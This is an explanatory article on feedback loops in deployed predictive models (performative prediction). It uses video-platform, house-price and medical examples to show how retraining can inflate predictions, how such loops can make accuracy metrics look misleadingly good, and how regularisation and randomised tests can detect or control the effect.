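# Feedback loops in deployed predictive models and how regularisation controls them

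## How a deployed model comes to learn from its own influence

A predictive model uses known information to estimate something unknown, such as how likely a borrower is to default, how long a drive will take or what a house will sell for. Most machine learning theory treats the world the model describes as fixed. Once an organisation deploys a model, though, people act on its predictions, and their actions can change the outcomes it was meant to predict. If the organisation then trains its next model on those outcomes, it creates a feedback loop, because the new model learns partly how the world works and partly how the previous model changed it. Some loops settle by themselves, while others inflate the predictions with each round of training. One way to control them is regularisation, which penalises large predictions or large model weights during training.

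Prediction is called performative when the deployed model changes the distribution of the data later used to judge or train it. The adjective comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance is a sentence that does something instead of describing something (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*). Saying "I apologise", for example, is itself an apology. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought the word into machine learning, and its first example is a bank. The bank estimates that an applicant is likely to default and charges a high interest rate to cover the risk, which makes default more likely.

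### A platform that predicts watch time

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) illustrates the loop with a video platform that predicts how many minutes a visitor will spend on each video and displays the videos with high predictions more prominently. Visitors watch prominent videos more, and the platform logs the watch times and fits its next model to them. A retraining round is one cycle of deploying a model, collecting the resulting data and fitting the next model.

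Each watch time in the log has two parts. One does not depend on the deployed model and reflects, say, the quality of the video. Hardt calls this part the stable signal, writes it f\*, and gives it a weight α. The other part comes from the display, and its size depends on the feedback strength β, which is how much the average outcome moves when the deployed prediction moves by one unit. If β is 0.5, raising a video's predicted watch time by one minute makes visitors watch it for half a minute longer on average. For a deployed prediction f, the average watch time is αf\* + βf.

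When β is positive, the prediction is self-fulfilling, since a high forecast helps to bring about a high outcome. A negative β makes it self-defeating. The usual example is a traffic forecast, where drivers hear that a road is clear and fill it up. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives two medical examples. A model that forecasts a patient's death can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, after which the patient dies. A model that forecasts a return to hospital can prompt follow-up care that keeps the patient at home. The second prediction is self-defeating, which is what the hospital wants. But if the hospital retrains on the results, the next model may rate such patients as safe, and the follow-up care may stop.

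*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) points out that a model's influence on an outcome creates a feedback loop only if someone uses the altered outcome again, for instance as training data. A platform that trained its model only once would influence its visitors but never learn from that influence. The paper also distinguishes influence on outcomes from influence on which data are collected. A lender learns about repayment only from people it lent to, and police record crime mostly where they patrol. If a voice assistant serves non-native speakers badly, they stop using it and drop out of its training data. The watch-time example concerns only influence on outcomes.

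### Five rounds of retraining

Suppose the platform fits each new model by least squares, so that it minimises the average squared gap between predicted and actual watch times. For any one video, the number that does this is the average watch time. The prediction in the next round is therefore the average that the current prediction produced:

f(t+1) = αf\* + βf(t)

This assumes that the platform has enough data to know each average exactly, that its model is flexible enough to give each video its own prediction, and that visitors respond only to the model now in use, with no habits carried over from earlier ones. The platform shows some videos far more often than others, but Hardt proves that this does not affect the update as long as every video still gets some views. Extra views change how often a video appears in the data, but not the best prediction for it.

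For example, suppose a video has α = 1 and f\* = 1, so that visitors would watch it for one minute on average if predictions had no effect. The model initially predicts zero.

| Retraining round | Prediction with β = 0.5 | Prediction with β = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 4.75 |
| 4 | 1.875 | 8.125 |
| 5 | 1.9375 | 13.1875 |

Both runs start with a prediction of zero, which adds no watching time, so the platform observes the baseline of one minute. The runs differ from the next round on. With β = 0.5, deploying a prediction of one minute adds half a minute of watching, so the next model predicts 1.5 minutes, and the gap to two minutes halves in every round. Two minutes is the stable point: a model that predicts it is already the best fit to the data it produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged. A prediction of two minutes adds one minute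 to the baseline, and visitors watch for two. In general, the stable point is αf\*/(1 − β). The factor that multiplies the distance to it in each round, here 0.5, is the contraction ratio, and retraining converges when the ratio's absolute value is below one.

With β = 1.5, every predicted minute causes a minute and a half of watching, and the prediction rises by more in each round. The formula for the stable point gives minus two minutes, which is impossible as a watch time, and retraining moves the prediction further away from it. At β = 1 exactly, there is no stable point, and the prediction climbs by one minute per round indefinitely. On a real platform, something would eventually stop the climb, such as the length of the video. If the video lasts ten minutes, the fifth prediction and all later ones are ten. Predictions for every other ten-minute video with the same feedback and a quality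 above zero also eventually reach ten, so the platform can no longer tell these videos apart.

With negative feedback of β = −0.5, the predictions are 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625, 0.6875 and so on, alternately overshooting and undershooting two thirds as they converge to it.

The model that settles at two minutes correctly predicts how long visitors watch the video, but they watch for that long because the platform promotes it as a two-minute video. In uninfluenced data, meaning the data that would exist with no model in use, the watch time would be one minute. Treating the settled prediction as a measure of the video itself therefore overrates the video by a factor of two. In general, the factor is 1/(1 − β), which would be ten at β = 0.9.

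If β is the same for every video, this inflation keeps them in the right order, and a platform that only needs a ranking might not care. But β may well differ between videos. Hardt also works out this case, in which each video has its own inflation. A video worth one minute with β = 0.5 settles at 2 minutes, while a video worth a minute and a half with β = 0.2 settles at 1.875 minutes, so the weaker video ranks higher.

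### From public forecasts to retrained models

A stable point is a prediction that comes true after people have reacted to it, and economists were debating whether such predictions exist long before anyone retrained a model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, trace the debate to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any economic forecast with authority and reach would change the economy and so invalidate itself. The sociologist Robert Merton coined the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 and illustrated it with a bank run, according to the handbook chapter *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009). Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, replied formally to Morgenstern by studying prices, as did Herbert Simon in the same year by studying election forecasts that draw voters towards the leader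 or the underdog. If the forecast and the outcome both lie between 0 and 1, a curve of the outcome against the forecast starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it. A curve without jumps must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere, and at that point the forecast comes true.

The proof does not show how to find the point. Palacio-Vera (2023) objects in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that a forecaster would have to know the whole response curve, including how far the public will believe the forecast. The result also does not carry over to every richer model of an economy. Jordan (1980) found in *On the predictability of economic events* that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. The proof also requires a response curve without jumps. Perdomo and colleagues describe a case in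 which the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least a half, and 1 whenever it is lower. With each retraining, the prediction switches between 1 and 0 and never settles.

The 2020 framework added retraining, a procedure companies already followed. Perdomo and colleagues replaced the single public forecast with a model that makes a separate prediction for each person or item, and they allowed deployment to change people's recorded features as well as their outcomes. They proved that plain retraining reaches a unique stable point if the training objective is well behaved and the model's influence is weak enough. Later work has relaxed the assumption that people's responses don't jump as the forecast changes. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives an efficient way to find forecasts that match, on average, the outcomes they cause, however erratically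 people respond. The forecaster trains a sequence of models and picks one of them at random for each prediction.

### Stable is not the same as best

A stable model fits the data it produces at least as well as any other model would. A different model would produce different data, though, and might fit them better than the stable model fits its own. The performative optimum is the model with the lowest error on the data it produces. Let D(θ) be the data that appear once model θ is in use, and Risk(θ, D) the average error of θ on data D. A model θ is stable if no other model θ′ has a Risk(θ′, D(θ)) lower than Risk(θ, D(θ)), where the data stay fixed. It is optimal if no θ′ has a Risk(θ′, D(θ′)) lower than Risk(θ, D(θ)), where the data change with the model.

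In the watch-time example, the stable model and the optimum coincide, provided that the spread of individual watch times around their average doesn't depend on what the model predicts. They differ when a prediction can make the outcome easier or harder to predict. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin. Without the model's influence, the coin lands heads with probability ½ + µ; a model that forecasts ½ + θ changes this to ½ + µ + βθ. The model that would be right without influence has θ = µ. The stable model has θ = µ/(1 − β), the same inflation as on the video platform, and the optimum has θ = µ/(1 − 2β). With µ and β both at 0.2, θ is 0.2 for the model that ignores influence, 0.25 for the stable model and about 0.33 for the optimum.

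| Model | Forecast of heads | Actual frequency of heads | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without influence | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.183 |

The optimal model exaggerates the chance of heads but still has the lowest error of the three, because the exaggeration pushes the coin further from fifty-fifty and makes it easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call lowering error by changing people's behaviour in this way steering, and distinguish it from learning, which lowers error by describing present conditions well. So it is not obvious that anyone outside the platform should want the optimal model, even if the platform could find it.

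Stability guarantees little about a model's accuracy. If an event happens with exactly the probability that a forecaster announces, a forecast of one half is correct and stable, but its average squared error is a quarter, the highest possible in this case. A forecast of certainty is equally correct and has no error. Perdomo proves that this problem is general: a forecast can agree with the outcomes in every group one checks and still explain none of the variation in those outcomes. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which methods for finding stable points converge on the model with the highest error on the data its own deployment produces.

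Retraining still heads for stable points because stability is easier to check than optimality. As Kehrenberg and colleagues note, one can check that a model is stable by refitting it on the data it produced and seeing whether it changes. Checking that it is optimal requires knowing what data every other model would have produced. The gap between stable and optimal models is often small. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, for suitably curved training objectives, this gap shrinks in proportion to the model's influence on the data.

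### The usual purpose of a penalty, and its purpose here

The most familiar form of regularisation is ridge regression, which Hoerl and Kennard proposed in 1970. An ordinary linear model multiplies each input by a weight, and least squares picks the weights that make the sum of squared errors as small as possible. Ridge regression minimises a sum of two terms instead:

(sum of squared errors) + λ × (sum of squared weights)

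The second term is the penalty, and λ sets its strength. At λ = 0 the penalty has no effect, and as λ grows the weights shrink towards zero.

People normally regularise a model because they have too little data. Suppose two inputs almost always move together, such as the length of a video and the size of its file. On a small sample, least squares may give one a huge positive weight and the other a huge negative weight, because their effects nearly cancel. On new videos they cancel less well, so the predictions are worse. Regularisation discourages such pairs by penalising large weights. The survey *Machine Learning Advances for Time Series Forecasting* (2020) describes this as accepting a small bias in exchange for estimates that vary less from sample to sample, and Hastie (2020), in *Ridge Regularization*, likewise treats the choice of λ, the strength of the penalty, as a trade between bias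 and variance. The goal is generalisation, meaning good predictions on data the model has not seen. The need for a penalty fades with more data. For a single input x and outcome y, the ridge weight is Σxy/(Σx² + λ), and as records accumulate, Σx² becomes much larger than any fixed λ.

None of this would help the platform with β = 1.5. It already knew every average exactly, but its predictions kept growing because each model was fitted perfectly to data that the previous model had inflated. Hardt penalises the predictions themselves, adding δf² to the squared error, to limit the model's influence on the next batch of data. A penalised model predicts lower values than the data support. The platform then promotes the video less, so visitors watch it less, and the next model has less inflation to build on. Collecting more data does not reduce the need for this kind of penalty.

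Perdomo and colleagues had already suggested a squared penalty in 2020 to make retraining converge when the training objective is too flat to ensure it. Their guarantees apply mainly to models with modest influence, while Hardt's guarantees cover positive feedback of any strength, provided the penalty grows with the feedback.

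## Why a model in a loop can look accurate

When people adjust their behaviour towards a deployed model's predictions, the outcomes move closer to the predictions, and the error falls even though the model has learned nothing. Teams can mistake this for improvement because they usually monitor a model by comparing its predictions with later outcomes, and they take a low or falling error on fresh data as a good sign.

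Suppose a website values a house at $520,000 when buyers would pay $500,000. If nobody sees the estimate, the house sells for about $500,000 and the website records an error of $20,000. If the buyer and seller see the estimate and give it half the weight when they settle on a price, the house sells for $510,000 and the recorded error is $10,000, even though the model is as wrong as before. In general, if the outcome is a weighted average of the true value and the prediction, with weight β on the prediction, the recorded error is (1 − β) times the true error.

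Retraining can further reduce the recorded error while moving the model's predictions away from the uninfluenced data. On the video platform with β = 0.5, the recorded error falls sixteenfold, from 0.5 minutes for the first retrained model to 0.03 minutes for the fifth. Yet the fifth model rates the video almost twice as high as it should, while the first retrained model rated it correctly.

A runaway loop is easier to spot at first. With β = 1.5, the recorded error grows by half each round, but it drops to zero once the predictions reach the length of the video.

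Testing the model on records held out from training does not help, because earlier predictions influenced those records too. The people in the data may also react to predictions differently from everyone else. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) consider an app that learns from its existing users but must also make predictions for potential ones. In their worst case, existing users behave as predicted while the wider population acts against the predictions, so the app does well in tests but predicts poorly for newcomers.

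### A simulated house-price website

Khritankov (2021) gave an early demonstration in *Analysis of Hidden Feedback Loops in Continuous Machine Learning Systems*, using a data set of Boston house prices. A simulated website starts with 30% of the houses, fits a model to three quarters of them and tests it on the rest. The other 70% then come up for sale one at a time. Each house sold replaces the oldest one in the website's data, so the website always holds the most recent 30%. After a fixed number of sales (20 in the published plots), it retrains and tests the model on this sliding window.

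The simulation describes users with two numbers, which Khritankov calls usage (p) and adherence (s). Usage is the probability that a user follows the model's estimate; a user who ignores it pays the original price in the data set. For a user who follows it, the simulation draws the logarithm of the price from a normal distribution centred on the estimate, with a variance of s times the model's mean squared error on held-out data. The name "adherence" is confusing, because a small s means that users follow the estimate closely.

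The website ran with two kinds of model, ridge regression and gradient-boosted trees. Ridge regression is linear and fairly rigid, while gradient-boosted trees add up the predictions of many small decision trees and can fit more irregular patterns. Khritankov scored both by R², the share of the variation in held-out prices that a model explains, with 1 being perfect.

For both models, R² climbed towards 1 over the rounds, and it climbed faster when more users followed the estimate or followed it more closely. Ridge regression started with the lower score but overtook the trees after several rounds. This happened because more and more of the prices in the window came from a linear model's own estimates, which a linear model fits very well, and not because ridge regression had captured anything new about Boston houses. The ridge penalty did not protect against this, because its strength was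 chosen by cross-validation on the same influenced prices.

R² did not rise in every setting. With p = 0.75, it approached 1 only when s was below 1.25 for ridge regression and below 0.5 for the trees. When fewer than half of the users followed the estimate, R² sometimes failed to approach 1 and could even fall, because the followers' random deviations added noise to the data. Retraining after almost every sale also kept the trees' R² from rising, while that of ridge regression rose over a much wider range of settings.

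In the simplest case, everyone follows the estimate, and new prices scatter around the estimates with s times the model's previous error variance. Once these prices fill the window, the measured error variance is roughly s times what it was. This variance keeps shrinking if s is below one and grows if s is well above one.

Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov (2024), in *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect in Machine Learning*, later gave mathematical conditions under which the prediction errors either collapse to zero, which they call a positive feedback loop, or spread out without limit. On synthetic data, the errors collapsed when every user copied the estimate exactly (p = 1, s = 0) and grew very large when every user followed it loosely (p = 1, s = 3). They hardly changed when only a tenth of users followed it (p = 0.1, s = 0.9). Both papers use simulated users, so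 the thresholds are a rough guide to when a loop is possible and may not carry over to a real market.

### When reported accuracy increases reliance

Khritankov assumes that users follow the estimate to a fixed degree. *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?* (Malik and Manzoor, 2023) instead models sellers who decide how much to rely on an estimate based on the accuracy the platform reports. This creates a second loop, between reported accuracy and reliance.

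The platform's estimate for a home is the average price of similar homes sold in the previous period. The seller also has a private guess, whose error has variance σ². She takes a weighted average of the two, and Malik and Manzoor call the estimate's weight reliance. Buyers do something similar, so the sale price moves towards the estimate. Reliance is the same quantity as the feedback strength β.

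Nobody observes the home's true value, so the platform measures its error against the sale price. The typical measured error is then (1 − β) times what it would be if the estimate were hidden. The platform reports this smaller error as greater confidence, for example by displaying a narrower range around the estimate. Sellers weigh the two sources by their apparent accuracy, which gives

β = σ² / (σ² + measured error variance)

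A smaller measured error therefore raises β, and a higher β shrinks the measured error again.

Malik and Manzoor work through an example with homes worth about a million dollars. Sellers' private guesses are typically off by $10,000. Before the platform displays its estimates, it measures their typical error as $20,000. The true error is only about $18,700, because sale prices are noisy. The left half of the table follows this example, and the right half starts with a more accurate model.

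| Round | Reliance (less accurate model) | Measured error | Reliance (more accurate model) | Measured error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before display | 0 | $20,000 | 0 | $14,100 |
| 1 | 0.20 | $16,000 | 0.33 | $9,400 |
| 2 | 0.28 | $14,400 | 0.53 | $6,700 |
| 3 | 0.33 | $13,500 | 0.69 | $4,300 |
| 4 | 0.35 | $12,900 | 0.84 | $2,200 |
| Equilibrium | 0.50 | $10,000 | 1 | $0 |

With the less accurate model, sellers' reliance on the estimate settles at one half. By then the measured error has halved, but the true error is still about $18,700. With the more accurate model, sellers end up relying on the estimate completely, and the measured error falls to zero. Each sale price then copies an estimate, and each estimate averages earlier sale prices, so no new information about what buyers want enters the system. Full reliance is the only equilibrium whenever the measured error before display is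 less than about twice the sellers' own error, so a more accurate model is more likely to end in this state.

Unlike the video platform's loop, this one does not inflate predictions on average. The true value f\* has a weight of α = 1 − β, so the stable point, αf\*/(1 − β), equals f\*. Some homes sell for too much and others for too little, but there is no general price bubble. At β = 1, the true value has no weight, and any price is a stable point.

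### What the model proves and what the housing data show

Malik and Manzoor prove that, in their model, the platform understates its true error at every equilibrium, and that full reliance is always an equilibrium. They also show that risk-averse sellers can end up worse off than without any estimate. Sellers who don't mind risk gain from reliance, because a shared estimate saves them the cost of slowly finding out what buyers will pay.

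Another proposition, that reliance raises the estimate's true error, is doubtful because the paper's algebra gives the term responsible the opposite sign. The term is tiny when each group of similar homes contains many sales, and the result about overconfidence does not depend on it. That result does assume that sellers believe the reported accuracy. If they knew the true error, reliance would stop reinforcing itself, although the platform could still understate its error.

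Malik and Manzoor's evidence from Zillow, an American property website, mainly concerns the model's assumptions. They found that sale prices respond to the displayed estimate. Average reliance was about 15%, so raising the estimate by $10,000 raises the expected sale price by about $1,500. Reliance ranged from roughly 10% for expensive homes to 50% for cheap ones. By the model's formula, 15% reliance lowers the measured error by 15%, far from a collapse, while 50% reliance halves it.

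Malik and Manzoor also point to a change in Zillow's displayed ranges after it announced a major update to its algorithm in June 2021. The range around an estimate was 22.69% wide in the three months before the update and 24.66% wide in the three months after, while the average error against sale prices fell from 4.36% to 3.41%. A more accurate algorithm would normally justify a narrower range, so the earlier ranges may have been too narrow. Malik and Manzoor say this makes overconfidence plausible but does not confirm their model. Zillow could have widened the ranges for other reasons, such as a new method of calculating them.

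Fu, Huang and colleagues (2025) reach a much more favourable conclusion about Zillow's estimate in *Unequal Impact of Zestimate on the Housing Market*, a later study in *Marketing Science*. They fitted a model of buyers' and sellers' decisions to data on homes in Pittsburgh and used it to work out the estimate's effects. The sample covers 4,027 properties listed between February and October 2019, according to NYU Stern's *Zillow's Zestimate*. On average, the estimate raised sellers' profits by 4.36% and buyers' surplus, the value they get from a home beyond what they pay, by 5.94%. Sellers who are surer of a home's value can hold out for a buyer who really wants it. Poorer neighbourhoods gained more than richer ones, even though the estimate is less accurate there, because people in them had less information to begin with.

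These benefits are compatible with a feedback loop. In Malik and Manzoor's model, too, sellers can gain when a common estimate reduces disagreement. Miller, in *Machine Learning Algorithm That Prices Properties' Value Benefitted Market*, notes that the Pittsburgh study treats the estimate as an unbiased signal of value and leaves out bidding wars. The study's sample also spans only nine months, so it is weak evidence about many rounds of retraining. *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead to Error Propagation?* is more directly relevant. It found that the Zillow loop exists but that simulated disturbances die out. The evidence therefore suggests that Zillow's loop is real but fairly mild. The collapse to full reliance remains theoretically possible and is more worrying in markets where people have little besides the algorithm to rely on.

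### A harmful model with a good score

In medicine, a model can score well because the decisions it guides harm patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example. Because palliative radiotherapy has side effects, a hospital decides to give it only to the end-stage cancer patients likely to live longest. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn it from the patients who benefited most.

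Doctors often judge such a model by its discrimination, meaning how well it ranks patients. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher forecast to a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome than to one who does not. Random guessing scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of the patients have slow-growing tumours and half have fast-growing ones. When the hospital treats everyone, 70% of the slow group and 50% of the fast group survive for six months. Without treatment, survival in the fast group falls to 30%. Deploying the model therefore lowers overall survival from 60% to 50%. But it also widens the gap between the groups, which makes survivors easier to identify and raises the AUC from 0.60 to 0.70.

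van Amsterdam and colleagues prove when this happens in a deliberately simple setting. The model uses one yes-or-no feature, the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one, and it now treats only patients whose forecast is above a threshold. If treatment makes the predicted outcome more likely in both groups, the AUC cannot fall after deployment. This holds however good or bad the model was on historical data. Whether patients are better off depends on which group's treatment changed:

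| Predicted outcome | Who received treatment before | AUC rises | AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, such as survival | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Good, such as survival | No one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Bad, such as a heart attack | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Bad, such as a heart attack | No one | Harmful | Beneficial |

In the last row, doctors start treating high-risk patients, and the treatment prevents some of their heart attacks. The model now separates patients less well, and a hospital that monitored only the AUC might withdraw it. Conversely, harmful deployments in numerical experiments sometimes raised the AUC by more than 0.1, even though the treatment effects were not unusually large.

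A model is calibrated if, for example, 30% of patients with a forecast of 30% have the outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated on historical data stays calibrated after deployment only if, for each group of patients, either the treatment did not change or the treatment has no effect. A calibrated forecast equals the group's actual outcome rate, so if the same forecast is right before and after deployment, the rate has not changed and the model has made no difference to outcomes.

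In the radiotherapy example, calibration does reveal the change, because the model forecasts 50% survival for the fast group and only 30% survive. The hospital would still have to work out whether the model or the new treatment policy was wrong. If it retrains the model, the next one forecasts 30%, the hospital keeps withholding treatment, and 30% survive. The harm continues, but the model is now stable and well calibrated, so there is no longer a gap between forecast and outcome to reveal it.

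*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a similar problem with a rule that denies ECMO (a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body) to patients whose predicted survival is below 10%. If the rule excludes patients who have had stem-cell transplants, their survival may get worse, and doctors will not find out whether improvements in the technology would have helped them. A prediction can also prevent learning without changing the outcome. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* includes predictions that change only how an outcome comes about. Once doctors have withdrawn treatment, they cannot tell from the records whether it could have prevented a patient's death.

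### Warning signs for a monitoring team

Teams can check for a feedback loop before launch. Khritankov advises them to ask first whether the training data come from people who rely on the predictions, or from an environment that those people affect. If so, a loop is possible, and the team should estimate how many users will follow the predictions and how closely. Khritankov suspects a loop when p is above 0.5 and s is below 1. The team can also simulate a round of use on two different data sets. If the model's scores on the two move closer together by a constant factor, this suggests a loop.

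An unexplained improvement after launch is a warning sign of a feedback loop. Khritankov recommends running a simple, stable baseline model alongside the main one and tracking its score. Nobody is improving the baseline, so a steady rise suggests the data are becoming easier to predict. In the house-price simulation, ridge regression would have worked well as this baseline because its score rose so readily. The world can also become more predictable for other reasons, such as a calmer housing market, so a rise is a reason to investigate but does not prove there is a loop. Another sign, which Veprikov and colleagues track in their simulations, is a growing concentration of prediction errors very close to zero. On a property website, this would mean more and more homes sell for almost exactly the estimate.

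Teams that publish a margin of error should check it against cases where people did not see the prediction. If the error is much larger in those cases, the published margin is probably too narrow. Malik and Manzoor suggest estimating a home's price using only sales for which the platform hid its estimate, though they warn that sellers may still look up the estimates of neighbouring homes.

When predictions guide treatment or other decisions, the team needs to track the decisions and people's outcomes separately for the groups that the model treats differently. Van Amsterdam and colleagues criticise American and European regulators for planning to monitor medical AI mainly by its predictive performance. They also caution that comparing outcomes before and after deployment can mislead, because other policies may have changed at the same time. They think the best test is a trial that gives randomly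 chosen caregivers access to the model and withholds it from others.

*Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes a test of whether predictions affect outcomes at all. The test, OP-AB, intervenes on a set number of cases and gives a yes-or-no answer. A team can repeat it at intervals, since a model with no influence at launch may gain some as more people trust it.

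## Measuring how strongly predictions move the data

The penalty a platform needs depends on its feedback strength β, but a platform can rarely estimate β from ordinary logs. Suppose the video platform predicts two minutes for a video and visitors watch it for two minutes on average. The prediction may have had no effect, or visitors may have watched for only one minute without the promotion, so that β = 0.5. Both explanations fit the log. Comparing videos doesn't show which is right, because a good model gives high predictions to good videos, so predictions and watch times rise together even when β is zero.

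*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) shows that this problem is general. If a model always makes the same prediction for the same features, its logs never contain two identical cases with different predictions, so more data of the same kind cannot separate the effect of the prediction from the effect of the features. The problem matters once the platform changes its model. If feedback is linear and an analyst uses the old logs to forecast watch times under a new model, the forecast's mean squared error rises by β² times the mean squared difference between the old and new predictions. With β = 0.5 and predictions that differ by two minutes, it rises by one squared minute.

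Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify three situations in which logs can be enough, provided that the platform recorded its predictions along with the outcomes:

- The predictions contain some randomness, so similar videos receive different predictions by chance.
- The predictions are discrete. If the platform rounds to whole minutes, videos with raw scores of 2.49 and 2.51 are almost identical, but it treats one as a two-minute video and the other as a three-minute video. A jump in watch time between them shows the effect of the prediction.
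- The model is more intricate than the real relationship between features and outcomes. If watch time would naturally rise smoothly with a video's length but the predictions zigzag, then zigzags in watch time must come from the predictions. This works only if the real relationship is in fact simple, which the logs cannot confirm.

### Adding random noise to live predictions

A platform can also create the randomness itself. In *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2013) proposed adding a little random noise to each prediction before deploying it, then checking whether later data correlate with the noise. Their example is a search engine that predicts which results are news, partly from how often people click on them. Featuring a result brings it more clicks, which makes it look more like news. In a large system where many models feed into each other, engineers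 may not know all the routes by which this can happen, but they can still use the noise to detect feedback because every route starts from the noisy prediction.

Write f for the model's prediction and ν for the noise, so that the platform deploys f + ν. The noise is independent of everything else about the video. If the next prediction correlates with it, beyond what chance would produce, the deployed prediction must have had an effect. The estimate of the feedback strength is

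β̂ = Cov(next prediction, ν) / Var(ν)

This measure is the slope from a regression of the next predictions on the noise. Wager and colleagues keep the model's weights fixed and let feedback act through its inputs, such as click rates. A platform that retrains its model can regress the observed watch time on the noise instead. In the watch-time example, both regressions give the same slope because the next unpenalised prediction equals the average watch time.

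For example, the platform could flip a coin for each video to decide whether to raise or lower its prediction by 0.1 minutes. The two groups will then have about the same mix of good and bad videos. If visitors watch the raised videos for 0.1 minutes longer on average than the lowered ones, a 0.2-minute difference in predictions has caused a 0.1-minute difference in outcomes, so β is 0.5.

The difficulty is that watch times vary a lot for other reasons. The standard error of the estimate is roughly

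(natural spread of the outcomes) / (spread of the noise × √n)

where n is the number of observations. If watch times typically vary by five minutes and the noise is 0.1 minutes, the platform needs a million observations for a standard error of 0.05. Doubling the noise would cut this to 250,000. So would halving the natural spread, which the platform can reduce by first subtracting the watch time it would expect from the current prediction.

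More noise also makes the live predictions worse, as *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (2015) points out. Wager and colleagues give formulas for this trade-off when a team wants to correct its predictions for linear feedback. Let M be the mean squared prediction. Ignoring the feedback adds β²M to the squared error, while measuring and correcting it adds Var(β̂)M plus the variance of the noise. They leave the best amount of noise to future work, but it is easy to calculate in this simple case. With a million observations, predictions of around two minutes and watch times that vary by five minutes, the best noise level is 0.1 minutes, which adds a total of 0.02 to the squared error. Ignoring a β of 0.5 would add 1. Measurement would be worthwhile for any β above about 0.07.

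Feedback can be nonlinear. If a website features only results whose scores exceed a threshold, a small change in the prediction has a large effect near the threshold and none elsewhere. To measure nonlinear feedback, Wager and colleagues first estimate the average next prediction for each current prediction. They subtract this average and fit a curve to the part that varies with the noise. The curve shows how feedback changes as the prediction rises, but not its overall level. If deploying any prediction added the same amount to every outcome, the method would not detect it.

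In a simulation on historical logs, they tested the method on a classifier from a working search engine, which was about to be more closely integrated with other predictive systems. They fitted the classifier on half of about 100,000 records and planted feedback in the other half. The planted rules had the form "if a certain input is high and the prediction is above zero, raise that input next time by a random amount". The predictions are log-odds, so zero means a probability of one half. The noise added to the predictions had a standard deviation of 0.1, which would move a probability of 50% to about 52.5%.

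Over five simulated periods, the method recovered the general shape of the feedback, though not perfectly. The planted rules made the test harder because they violated the method's assumption that feedback depends only on the prediction, although the researchers made it easier by specifying where the method should look for a jump. In six further simulations with 100,000 pairs of predictions each, the method fitted the feedback curve accurately every time, including once when there was no feedback.

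These tests leave out competition between videos. The simple formula assumes that the noise on one video does not affect the others, but on a live platform, promoting one video on a crowded page pushes another down. If visitors have a fixed amount of time, the experiment would find a positive β even though raising every prediction together would add no watching time. The platform could reduce the problem by randomising whole groups of visitors instead of single videos, but it would then have fewer independent observations.

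### How many random predictions a test needs

Yes-or-no predictions can't be shifted by a little noise, so the experimenter has to assign some of them entirely at random. OP-AB, the test from *Actions Have Consequences*, gives each case a prediction of 0 or 1 by coin flip and compares how often the outcome occurs in the two groups. Because the prediction differs by one unit between the groups, the difference in their outcome rates estimates β. A team can run the test while still collecting training data, before it has built a model.

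The paper gives a formula for the number of cases needed. If the outcome has probability a₀ after a prediction of 0 and a₁ after a prediction of 1, each group needs about

N = 3.841 × [2(a₀ + a₁) − (a₀ + a₁)²] / [2(a₀ − a₁)²]

The constant 3.841 corresponds to a 5% significance level. The team needs about 175 cases per group to distinguish a rate of 30% from one of 40%, and about 16,300 per group to distinguish 30% from 31%. These estimates are low because the formula puts the average test result exactly at the threshold for significance, so the test would miss the effect about half the time. With roughly twice as many cases, the test would detect it four times out of five.

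*Actions Have Consequences* also tries the test on real data from ZOZOTOWN, a fashion website that had randomly placed some recommended clothes on the left, in the centre or on the right of the page. Position stood in for the prediction, and a click was the outcome. Position had a statistically significant effect on clicks in the men's data but not in the women's. The effect in the men's data was so small that the test detected it in only about half of random samples of 100,000.

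The test compares averages, so it can miss feedback that raises outcomes in some cases and lowers them in others. Random predictions can also do harm. A video platform loses little by promoting the wrong video for a day, but a hospital could not ethically issue random forecasts for seriously ill patients if doctors would act on the forecasts.

### Separating the model's drift from other drift

Data also change for reasons unconnected with the model, which machine learning researchers call concept drift. Standard drift detectors show when the data change, but not whether the model caused the change. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2025) presents the CheckerBoard method, which is designed to make this distinction. It tests for a model's influence on which cases arrive. For example, if a lender approves applicants of a certain kind, others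 like them may start to apply.

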